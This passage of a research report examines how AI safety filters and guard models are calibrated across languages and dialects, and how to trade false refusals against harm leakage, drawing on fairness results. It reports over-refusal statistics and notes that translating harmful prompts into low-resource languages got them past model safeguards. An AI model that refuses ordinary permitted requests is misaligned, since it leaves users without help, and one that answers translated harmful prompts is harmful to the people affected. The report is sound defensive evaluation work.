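ECE = Σ (n_bin / n) × |f_bin − p_bin|

Most studies of language models apply this to confidence, the probability a model gives to its chosen answer, and compare it with the share of answers that were right.

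A low ECE can be misleading for a safety filter. If the provider applies Language A's conversion to Language B, the ECE is only about 1%, even though the filter gives a 48% chance of harm to requests whose true chance is 12%. Nearly all requests in B have low scores, where the stated and true probabilities are both close to zero, so the average error is small. The filter badly overestimates the risk of only a few requests, but those are among the ones it refuses.

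The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017. It divides the logarithm of the odds by one number, the temperature, which researchers choose to fit a set of labelled examples. A temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%. Any temperature leaves 50% unchanged and keeps the predictions in the same order.

Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 50% unchanged and moves all others toward or away from it, so it cannot correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. Language B's probabilities need a temperature of 2 and a constant subtracted afterwards. With the temperature alone, a score of 2 would become a 17.5% chance of harm, much further from the true 3.0% than the uncorrected 4.3%. Platt scaling, an older method, also fits the constant and is probably the safer choice for a filter that rarely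 receives harmful requests.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on content moderation in English. Each model had to flag or pass about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Six older open models that were not built for moderation were all overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 12.5% and 36.8%. After Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items, the ECE on the other half was between 3.5% and 11.8%. The best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0, so the original probabilities were far too extreme.

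Scaling did not change any decisions. Both before and after it, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo also had one of the lowest calibration errors before scaling, so a provider that chose its moderator by ECE could have picked the model that missed the largest share of harmful items. Llama's calibration error was still the highest after scaling, as one would expect of a model that flags so much.

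Half of the test items are harmful, so a provider would need to adjust the corrected probabilities for prevalence before using them on live traffic. An item with a 50% chance of harm in the test is equally typical of harmful and harmless items, so where only 1% of requests are harmful, its chance of harm is 1%. A prediction of 90% becomes about 8%. A provider that applies the cost rule to scores calibrated on a balanced benchmark without this adjustment will refuse far too many requests.

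### Does a correction fitted in English work elsewhere?

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 25 open decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question. Companies use them to route requests and to serve as guardrails. The study compares each of 13 languages with English on the same items, in tasks ranging from school subjects to spotting harmful requests.

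Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8, so the models became more overconfident. The gap was wider on safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3.

For each model, the researchers set a confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in English were right. At the same threshold, only 90.0% were right in Tamil and 90.6% in Swahili, so the error rate roughly doubled. (These errors include wrong answers of every kind, so they don't measure false refusals or leakage.) With 500 labelled Tamil examples, the researchers could set a new threshold that brought accuracy back to 94.8%. But a threshold that gives 95% accuracy accepts only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 86% in English. The models were also worse at ranking right answers above wrong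 ones in Tamil, with an AUC of 0.853 against 0.895 on the same items in English. The new threshold corrected the miscalibration, but it rejected more answers because the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more in Tamil.

The team then compared one temperature fitted on 500 English examples with a separate temperature for each language, fitted on 500 examples in that language. The table shows the average ECE across the non-English languages.

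| Models | No correction | English temperature | Own-language temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 built on Gemma 4 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 8 built on Qwen3.8 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 built on Qwen3.5 | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| 2 that combine Gemma and Qwen | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| All 25 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% |

For the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 models, the English temperature alone gave 60% to 70% of the improvement. Much of their miscalibration was therefore common to all languages, and a provider with no labelled Tamil data could still have removed a good part of it. For the two Qwen3.5 models, the English temperature nearly tripled the error, and even a temperature fitted on the right language increased it. With only 50 examples per language, the average error was 4.1%, the same as with no correction.

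A provider also can't assume that every model errs in the same direction. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on translated exam questions in eight model families. Llama 3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in 14 other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Olmo 3 was slightly better calibrated outside English than in it. Although miscalibration varied by model, confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English in all eight families.

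### When a shared threshold catches nothing

The most extreme example comes from watermark detectors, which score text for a hidden statistical pattern that an AI model leaves in its output. These detectors don't judge harm, but whoever runs one has to choose a threshold. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods on three models in 11 languages. They set thresholds that flagged at most 1% of text without a watermark.

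On Google's Gemma-3-4B, the detector for the Unigram watermarking method had an average AUC of 0.986, so it could rank the texts almost perfectly. But with one threshold shared by all the languages, it caught 0% of watermarked text in every language. With a separate threshold for each language, it caught 79.9% on average.

Most of the trouble came from text that Gemma had written in a language other than the one requested, rather than from a need for separate thresholds. This text had raised the shared threshold from 4.53 to 14.14. Once the researchers removed that text, a shared threshold caught 98.7%. A small amount of strange text could similarly distort a safety threshold that a provider sets on pooled traffic.

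Results from a second method, XSIR, on Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence that scores can shift between languages. The shared threshold caught 21.5% of watermarked text, while separate thresholds for each language caught 79.4%. Removing text in the wrong language made almost no difference. The shared threshold caught 82% of watermarked text in Hindi and 17% in English.

Both of these cases involve base models, which continue a text instead of answering a user. Detection was much worse in models tuned to follow instructions. Figures from Nemecek and colleagues suggest that overlap is the cause, because separate thresholds raised detection only from 44% to 48%, averaged over the 18 combinations of method and model. They attribute the poor detection mostly to calibration here too, because AUC was above 0.5 in all but one case. But an AUC above 0.5 shows only that a detector beats guessing, which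 it can do even with a great deal of overlap.

### Where shifted scores come from

An earlier example from content moderation is close to a pure shift in scores. *Toxic Bias* (2023) examined Perspective API, a Google tool that many online platforms used to score comments for toxicity. The tool gave German text higher scores than text in any other language tested, even when the text was a random Wikipedia summary. Such summaries are presumably no more toxic in German than in French. The study could not establish the reason, because outsiders had no access to the model or its training data.

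People who label training data can shift a filter's scores for a dialect if they don't know that dialect. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. A filter trained on labels made without that information would learn to score ordinary speech in the dialect too high. Recalibration would not reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the calibration data, because those labels would contain the same error. The provider needs labels from people who speak the dialect.

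Script can also matter within a single language. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models represent such text separately from both the native script and English. A temperature fitted on Hindi typed in its native script may therefore be wrong for Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters, even though a provider would probably count both groups as one population.

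Developers often make up for a shortage of data in a language by translating English examples, but the translations may not resemble what people write. Du and colleagues tested their models on the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. On two benchmarks, the models did better on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil reading comprehension, accuracy was 92.6% on the machine translation and 83.5% on the human one, probably because language models stay closer to the English wording. If so, a filter trained on their translations has learned a kind of Tamil that few people write, and testing it on similar translations will not reveal the problem.

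Poor translation of the test prompts explains little of the difference between languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in 10 languages. For each prompt in each language, they estimated how much harder it was to refuse than its English version and the language's general difficulty would predict. Translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although severe mistranslations caused some of the largest. In languages with little training data, the models were also more likely to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another, as one would expect if more requests in those languages fall close to the line between refusal and compliance.

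### Why harmful and harmless requests overlap more in some languages

Researchers disagree about whether overlap is a serious problem inside the models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that it is not. The models it studied refused only 43.9% of harmful prompts in languages with little training data, compared with 87.9% in languages with plenty of it. Yet their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as in English. Resetting the decision threshold with a few examples from the language recovered much of the lost refusal. For Gemma-2-9B, examples from one such language helped almost as much in the others as in that language, which suggests that the shift was similar across them.

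Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise harmful English prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it in nine other languages. When the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, the AUC was at least 0.977 in every language. They then used XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and unsafe prompts that resemble them. The AUC was still 0.997 in English, but it was 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and only 0.56, little better than guessing, in Amharic. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results.

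The two studies may both be right about the prompts they used. Most people's requests don't resemble requests for weapons, and a shifted threshold could explain most of the errors on them. But nurses, chemists and crime novelists send requests like those in XSTest. If the probe represents real filters reasonably well, an Amharic-speaking nurse will get many false refusals that no choice of threshold can prevent without letting harmful requests through.

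But the probe learned only from English, so its failure in Amharic could mean either that the model does not distinguish the prompts or that it distinguishes them in a way an English probe misses. Balani and Panda did not train a probe on Amharic, which would help show which explanation is right. *Minionese* (2026) offers some support for both. In three models, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts weakened in languages with less training data. In most of the failures, however, the models still represented the prompt as harmful, and the signal to refuse was too weak to cross the decision threshold.

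Tokenisation is one suspected cause of the overlap. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and some languages need many more tokens than others. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Hindi more than four times. A language's script predicts this difference better than the amount of training data does. If a model has to assemble each word from many fragments, the signs of harm may be fainter by the end of the prompt, where the probe measures them.

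In Balani and Panda's data, AUC tended to fall more for languages with more tokens per word. Hindi is an exception. Qwen uses slightly more tokens per word for Hindi than for Amharic, yet switching to the harder prompts lowered AUC by 0.07 for Hindi and 0.42 for Amharic. Translation quality does not explain the losses either, since the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, but AUC fell by 0.21 for Telugu and by 0.04 or less for the other two. With only nine languages, the study could not separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training data.

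The model a filter is built on may matter more than anything the filter's developer does later. In the tests by Du and colleagues, all eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The unmodified Qwen3.8 had the same weakness. Training it on English maths problems raised its accuracy on Tamil maths from 56% to 84%, but training it on English examples of toxic text left its accuracy on Tamil toxicity at about 50%. Recognising abuse may depend on knowing insults, slang and allusions that a model does not learn from English examples.

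## How far do false refusal and harm leakage differ across languages?

Most studies that compare AI safety across languages measure only false refusals or only harm leakage, so they cannot show whether a filter that refuses less in Swahili than in English is more accurate in Swahili or just more lenient. A model that performs poorly in Swahili can also produce text that neither refuses a request nor answers it. The most useful studies measure both errors, or at least count these unusable answers separately.

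### Five systems in eleven languages

The fullest comparison of both errors is *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026), which tested five open systems on hate speech in English and ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test sentences. Each language had about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, and about 140 hateful sentences without slurs, swear words or open insults. A system that only detects offensive words will flag many of the harmless sentences and miss many of the hateful ones.

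The simplest system was a list of such words. The second was a toxicity classifier, which scores text for abuse. The other three were guard models: two versions of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion weights) and PolyGuard (7 billion). The table gives their error rates in English, Arabic and romanised Hindi, which is Hindi typed in Latin letters.

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Hateful missed, English | Hateful missed, Arabic | Hateful missed, Hindi |
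|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script. Comparing false flags alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Hindi speakers get the best service. PolyGuard flagged 60% of the hateful Hindi sentences and 57% of the harmless ones, and the large Qwen3Guard flagged 23% and 20%, so a flag from either model is almost no evidence that a sentence in romanised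 Hindi is hateful.

In Arabic, PolyGuard had its highest rate of false flags, and it missed nearly three times as much hate as in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present this as one language getting the worst of both errors. The evidence for the missed hate is much stronger, because PolyGuard's false-flag rate ranged only from 57% to 69% across the eleven languages, and the researchers found that chance alone could produce a range that wide.

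They also compared each system with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. The next table gives AUCs for the systems, except for the word list, which produces no score to rank sentences by. For the word list and the annotators, it gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that they labelled correctly. The two measures are comparable because the AUC of a yes-or-no decision equals its balanced accuracy.

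| | English | Average of nine languages (all except Arabic and Hindi) | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native annotators | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

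In 51 of 55 system-language combinations, the system was reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, so the standard for comparison was low. The Arabic and Hindi sentences were not especially hard for people who speak those languages.

The larger guard models were much better in nine languages and hardly better in the other two. The gap in AUC between the best and worst language therefore grew, from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. In English, the large Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one. In Arabic, it flagged 15 percentage points fewer harmless sentences but missed 14 points more of the hateful ones, so it mostly just became more lenient. PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, so training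 on a language does not guarantee good results. However, only one pair of models differs mainly in size, and others might scale differently.

The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so its shared threshold of 0.5 would pass a typical harmless sentence in French but flag one in Portuguese. Its AUC was also poor in every language, and lowest in English.

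These figures don't describe ordinary use. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, and developers built the guard models to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. Each language also has its own sentences rather than translations of a shared set, so some of the differences between languages may come from the tests. The hateful sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates. But the gaps could be wider for languages such as Somali, because none of the eleven languages tested is among those with the least training data.

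All three researchers have a stake in Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour online. Their paper argues that detectors should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, an approach the company uses. They didn't test any Tuteliq product. They have released their code and the systems' output on every sentence, so others can check the results.

### Dialects of English

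English speakers don't all get the same error rates either. In their 2019 work on annotators, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a bias against African American English in all five. English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, as Sabadin and colleagues point out.

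Some evidence suggests that the same communities also get less protection. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would probably block more harmless messages from Black users and miss more of the abuse aimed at them. This research all concerns toxicity labels and classifiers, though, and current chat models' refusal rates across dialects may be quite different.

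### Responses that neither refuse nor help

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models from 2024 the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. A language model sorted the responses into refusals, answers and unclear responses, most of which were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Dahir, a native speaker, checked a sample of these labels. He also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali and labelled those responses himself.

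| Model | Harmful refused, English | Harmful refused, Somali | Harmful answered, English | Harmful answered, Somali | Harmful unclear, Somali | Harmless refused, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 4% |

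In Somali, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 40 and 93 percentage points. Leakage rose by at most 12 points, and Aya's fell, because most of the lost refusals were replaced by gibberish.

Llama's false refusal rate in Somali was zero, the best of the four, but Dahir found only 2% of its responses to harmless requests helpful. It refused almost nothing in Somali because it understood almost nothing. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests and only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali can have had little to do with harm. (There was no harmless control in English, so the study cannot show whether false refusals were more common in Somali.)

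Gemma was the most capable model in Somali. It refused harmful requests most often and gave helpful responses to 32% of the harmless ones. But when Dahir reread the 30 answers that the models had given to harmful requests, he found nine coherent passages, all from Gemma. A model needs some grasp of a language to do harm in it, so improving a model's Somali could increase leakage unless its developer also improves its refusals.

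In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure in much stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. They tested harmful and harmless prompts in English and several African languages, and counted off-target responses separately from refusals and answers. Each harmless prompt closely resembled a harmful one. For example, one harmful prompt asked for a guide to cheating in online exams, and its harmless counterpart asked for a guide to getting an edge in them.

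The next table averages the results for the eight models with published figures for both kinds of prompt. The African figures cover Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yorùbá.

| Prompts | Answered | Refused | Off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 15.8% | 79.0% | 5.3% |
| Harmful, African languages | 19.6% | 64.0% | 16.4% |
| Harmless, English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% |
| Harmless, African languages | 32.5% | 39.6% | 27.9% |

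The models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. Akinode and colleagues see no clear split in these refusals between English and the African languages. All eight models refused somewhat less on average in the African languages, but three of them refused more in Hausa than in English. Off-target responses differed more clearly and were more than twice as common in the African languages. Speakers of those languages therefore got fewer answers to harmless requests, even though the models refused them less often.

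A lower leakage rate can also be misleading, because it doesn't always mean that models refuse more. Native speakers of each language rated five models' responses to the same 50 harmful prompts. The models answered 22% of the prompts in Amharic and 29% in Swahili, but they refused only 15% in Amharic, compared with 62% in Swahili. The other 63% of the Amharic responses were off target. When xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, off-target responses to one set of harmful Amharic prompts fell from 50% to 27%, and leakage rose from 13% to 18%. Grok 4.3 also refused more of these prompts, but its better understanding seems to have led to more harmful answers as well.

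All the figures in the table come from labels by GPT-4.1, a language model that is less reliable in some languages. Its labels matched those of most native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% of the time in Amharic. The native speakers checked its labels only on harmful prompts, so its errors on harmless ones are unknown. Differences of a few points could easily come from labeling errors.

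### The kind of request can matter more than the language

Prompts that resemble harmful ones produce far more refusals than ordinary questions do. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark that physicians and other experts checked in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, and three other commercial models each refused 0.06% or less. Of the 400 questions in each language, GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. In the tests by Akinode and colleagues, it refused 45% of harmless English prompts that resembled harmful ones, so the type of question affected its refusal rate much more than the language of a medical question did.

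A low refusal rate did not guarantee good medical answers. Across ten models, a language model acting as judge gave low scores to 10% of answers in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. The decline in quality came from the open and medically specialised models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which almost never refused, did about as well in languages with less data as in the others.

The content of a request also affects leakage. In English, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 2% of the harmful prompts that Akinode and colleagues took from an existing benchmark, but 20% of those that people in Nigeria wrote for the study. The Nigerian prompts referred to local institutions, exams and conflicts. The team had discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the rest were harder by design. But tests that only translate English prompts will miss requests like these. Because the increase also appears in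 English, language cannot be its only cause.

Some harmless requests necessarily contain hateful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language, as a moderator might. Refusal rates in English ranged from 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These rates include answers that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so some responses counted as refusals still completed the task. Posts about nationality, religion or politics were more common among the refusals than in the original collections.

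The range was even wider with posts in other languages. Gemma-2-9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Each language had its own collection of posts, so the Spanish ones may have been worse.

A second experiment by Im and colleagues shows the effect of language more clearly because it used the same posts in both languages. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 11.8% of the posts in one English collection, but 1.1% when the researchers first translated them into Chinese. The translation may have softened some of the posts. Im and colleagues suspect that models often fail to recognise hateful Chinese text. If so, the low false refusal rate comes from a weakness that would also cause harm leakage.

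### Models that leak most in English

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Researchers have since expected leakage to be worst in such languages, but many newer models don't follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University found that 22 of 61 model configurations leaked more in English than in any of the other nine languages they tested.

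A configuration is a model run with a particular amount of randomness, and the 61 configurations came from only 16 models. The 22 configurations that leaked most in English were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. When the researchers used only one configuration for each model, six of the 16 models leaked most in English. Grok models without step-by-step reasoning answered 35% of harmful prompts in English and 19% in Bengali. OpenAI's models more often leaked most in Swahili or Javanese.

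A raw leakage rate can be high because the model is weak, the prompts are difficult or the language causes trouble. The researchers separated these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to tell able students from easy questions. They estimated the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model's general robustness is θ, and δ is how much more or less robust it is in this language than in English. The prompt's difficulty in English is β. The language adds difficulty γ equally to all prompts, and τ is the extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. Finally, α measures how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

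Suppose α is 1 and a model's robustness exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 3 in English, so the chance of a safe response is 95%. If Swahili makes every prompt harder by 0.5, the chance falls to 92%. If this prompt is harder by a further 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 62%. The last drop would be specific to one prompt, so a provider would look for its cause in the wording or the concept before blaming the model's Swahili in general. For example, one prompt with a very large τ asked in English how to hot-wire a car, but its Bengali version asked how to warm up a car.

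The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because making a whole language harder has the same effect as making every prompt in it harder by the same amount. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages and kept τ close to zero for those. For the other prompts, the method pulls τ towards zero unless the responses provide good evidence for a gap. All the language terms are set to zero in English, but that choice does not explain the result, because between 19 and 22 configurations still leaked most in English when each of the other languages was used as the reference.

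For Grok, the estimates of δ were mostly positive outside English, meaning the models were more robust there than in English even after allowing for the prompts and languages. But this result depends partly on the prompts. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations again leaked most in English, but eight fewer were from Grok and eight more were from OpenAI.

A model could look safer outside English because it fails to understand the language. Zhang and colleagues found such failures in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and removing them changed the leakage rates by less than one percentage point. But they counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, even though a confused model can refuse too. By contrast, in a test by Akinode and colleagues, who used the broader category of off-target responses, Grok 4.3 looked safer in African languages mainly because more of its responses were off-target.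 Its leakage fell from 17.9% in English to 11.6% in the African languages, while its refusals hardly changed and its off-target responses rose from 3.4% to 10.3%.

The Stanford study did not include a separate set of harmless prompts, so it also cannot show whether the models that leaked less outside English recognised harm better or just refused more of everything. A language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless on their face. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. Refusing to answer it would count as a safe response in the study, although most people would call it a false refusal.

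### Which differences recur from model to model

Models produce more unusable responses in languages with less training data, which is the most consistent difference across languages. Of the 16 models that Akinode and colleagues tested on harmful prompts, 15 gave more off-target responses in African languages than in English, and 14 refused less often. All four models that Dahir tested did both in Somali. The problem is smaller in better-resourced languages such as Swahili and in newer models.

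Leakage varies more. It was higher in the African languages than in English for ten of the 16 models and lower for the other six. Those six included all three Grok models, a finding that agrees with the Stanford results. In the Stanford study, DeepSeek's models answered only about 3% of harmful prompts overall and leaked most in English, but DeepSeek-3.2 leaked more in the African languages than in English. Models from the same company can also differ. Claude Haiku 4.5's leakage rose from 14% in English to 33% in the African languages, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 11% to 8%.

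Which language gets the most refusals also depends heavily on the model. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models in eight languages on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, such as winning a promotion that would displace the person above. It also included requests that models often refuse for other reasons. The requests about power did not ask for anything illegal, so many of the refusals were probably unnecessary, though people could reasonably disagree about some.

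Averaged over all the models, refusal rates in the eight languages were within five percentage points of each other for every type of request. Individual models differed far more between languages. For each model, Martorell and colleagues divided the odds of a refusal in the language it refused most by the odds in the language it refused least. This ratio was 1.5 to 2 times as large as chance would produce. Each model tended to refuse the same languages more across types of request, but there was almost no agreement between models about which languages those were. Agreement was only slightly higher between models from the same country. A provider therefore cannot use another company's results to predict which of its own users will get the most refusals, and its model may differ widely between languages even if the average difference across many models is small.

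## Can every population have the same error rates?

A provider can give two populations the same false refusal rate, or the same leakage rate, by setting a separate threshold for each. It can match both rates only if the filter tells harmful requests from harmless ones equally well in both populations, or if the provider deliberately adds mistakes in the population where the filter works better. If the two populations also differ in prevalence, equal error rates conflict with other reasonable definitions of fairness.

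Much of the research on this question grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both descriptions were accurate and that the first followed from the second.

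### What a provider could make equal

ProPublica's complaint corresponds to unequal false refusal rates. When these rates are equal, a harmless request has the same chance of refusal whoever sends it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this kind of condition equal opportunity, because it protects the people who deserve the good outcome, here an answer. A provider could instead equalise leakage, so that a harmful request has the same chance of getting through in every language. The paper's stricter condition, equalised odds, requires both.

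Northpointe's defence corresponds to requiring that the same share of refusals be correct in every population. This resembles equal calibration, which requires a score of 5% to mean a 5% chance of harm in every population. But calibration applies to each score separately, while the share of correct refusals is an average over all requests above the threshold, including those far above it.

The table keeps Language A's threshold at 2 and shows the threshold Language B needs under each rule. At its threshold, Language A has a false refusal rate of 2.3% and a leakage rate of 15.9%, and 27% of its refusals are correct.

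| What B has in common with A | Threshold in B | False refusal rate in B | Leakage rate in B | Refusals in B that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score at the threshold | 2.00 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 7% |
| Probability of harm at the threshold | 2.25 | 4.0% | 59.9% | 9% |
| False refusal rate | 2.50 | 2.3% | 69.1% | 12% |
| Leakage rate | 1.00 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 3% |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 3.28 | 0.3% | 90.0% | 27% |

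In every row, the two languages are equal in some respect, but B never matches both of A's error rates because its scores overlap too much. B's leakage rate ranges from 16% to 90%. In the last row, the provider makes refusals in B as trustworthy as those in A by refusing only the most blatant requests, which lets nine out of ten harmful ones through.

### The conflict when prevalence differs

Languages A and B have the same prevalence, so B's problem comes entirely from the overlap in its scores. A difference in prevalence causes a separate conflict, which would remain even if the filter worked equally well in every language.

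Suppose a third invented population, Language C, has the same scores as A, but only 0.1% of its requests are harmful. At a threshold of 2, C has the same two error rates as A. But only 3.6% of its refusals are correct.

A short calculation shows that the provider cannot repair this without giving up something else. Let v be the share of refusals that are correct, p the prevalence, m the leakage rate and f the false refusal rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for v gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

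f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two populations have the same v and the same m, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on prevalence, so if prevalence differs, f must differ too. The only exception is a filter that never refuses a harmless request, for which v is 1 and f is 0 in every population.

For Language C, the first factor is about a tenth of A's. To match A's leakage rate and its share of correct refusals, the filter would need a false refusal rate of 0.23% in C, which it cannot reach at that leakage rate. Raising C's threshold to 3 makes 27% of refusals correct, as in A, but lets half of the harmful requests through. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same false-negative rate and the same share of correct high-risk ratings, the false-positive rate for Black defendants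 would have had to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in each group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in each group.

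All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. The core of the argument is brief. Calibrated scores in a population average out to its prevalence, so if harmless requests score x on average and harmful ones y,

(1 − p)x + py = p

and therefore

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two populations with different values of p can have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, meaning y is 1 and x is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can approximately hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

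The second exception applies to languages A and B because 1% of requests are harmful in both, but it helps little. The simplest way to meet all three conditions is to give every request a score of 1%, but the filter could then only answer everything or refuse everything. More informative scores can also meet the conditions, though A's would have to become less informative than they are now.

Equal prevalence can also be an artefact of the test. If a provider tests each language on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, prevalence will be the same in every language, and the conflict will seem to have gone away until the provider looks at live traffic. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a similar problem in hiring. Sariola and colleagues found that resampling the data to equalise base rates produced apparent parity on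 the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

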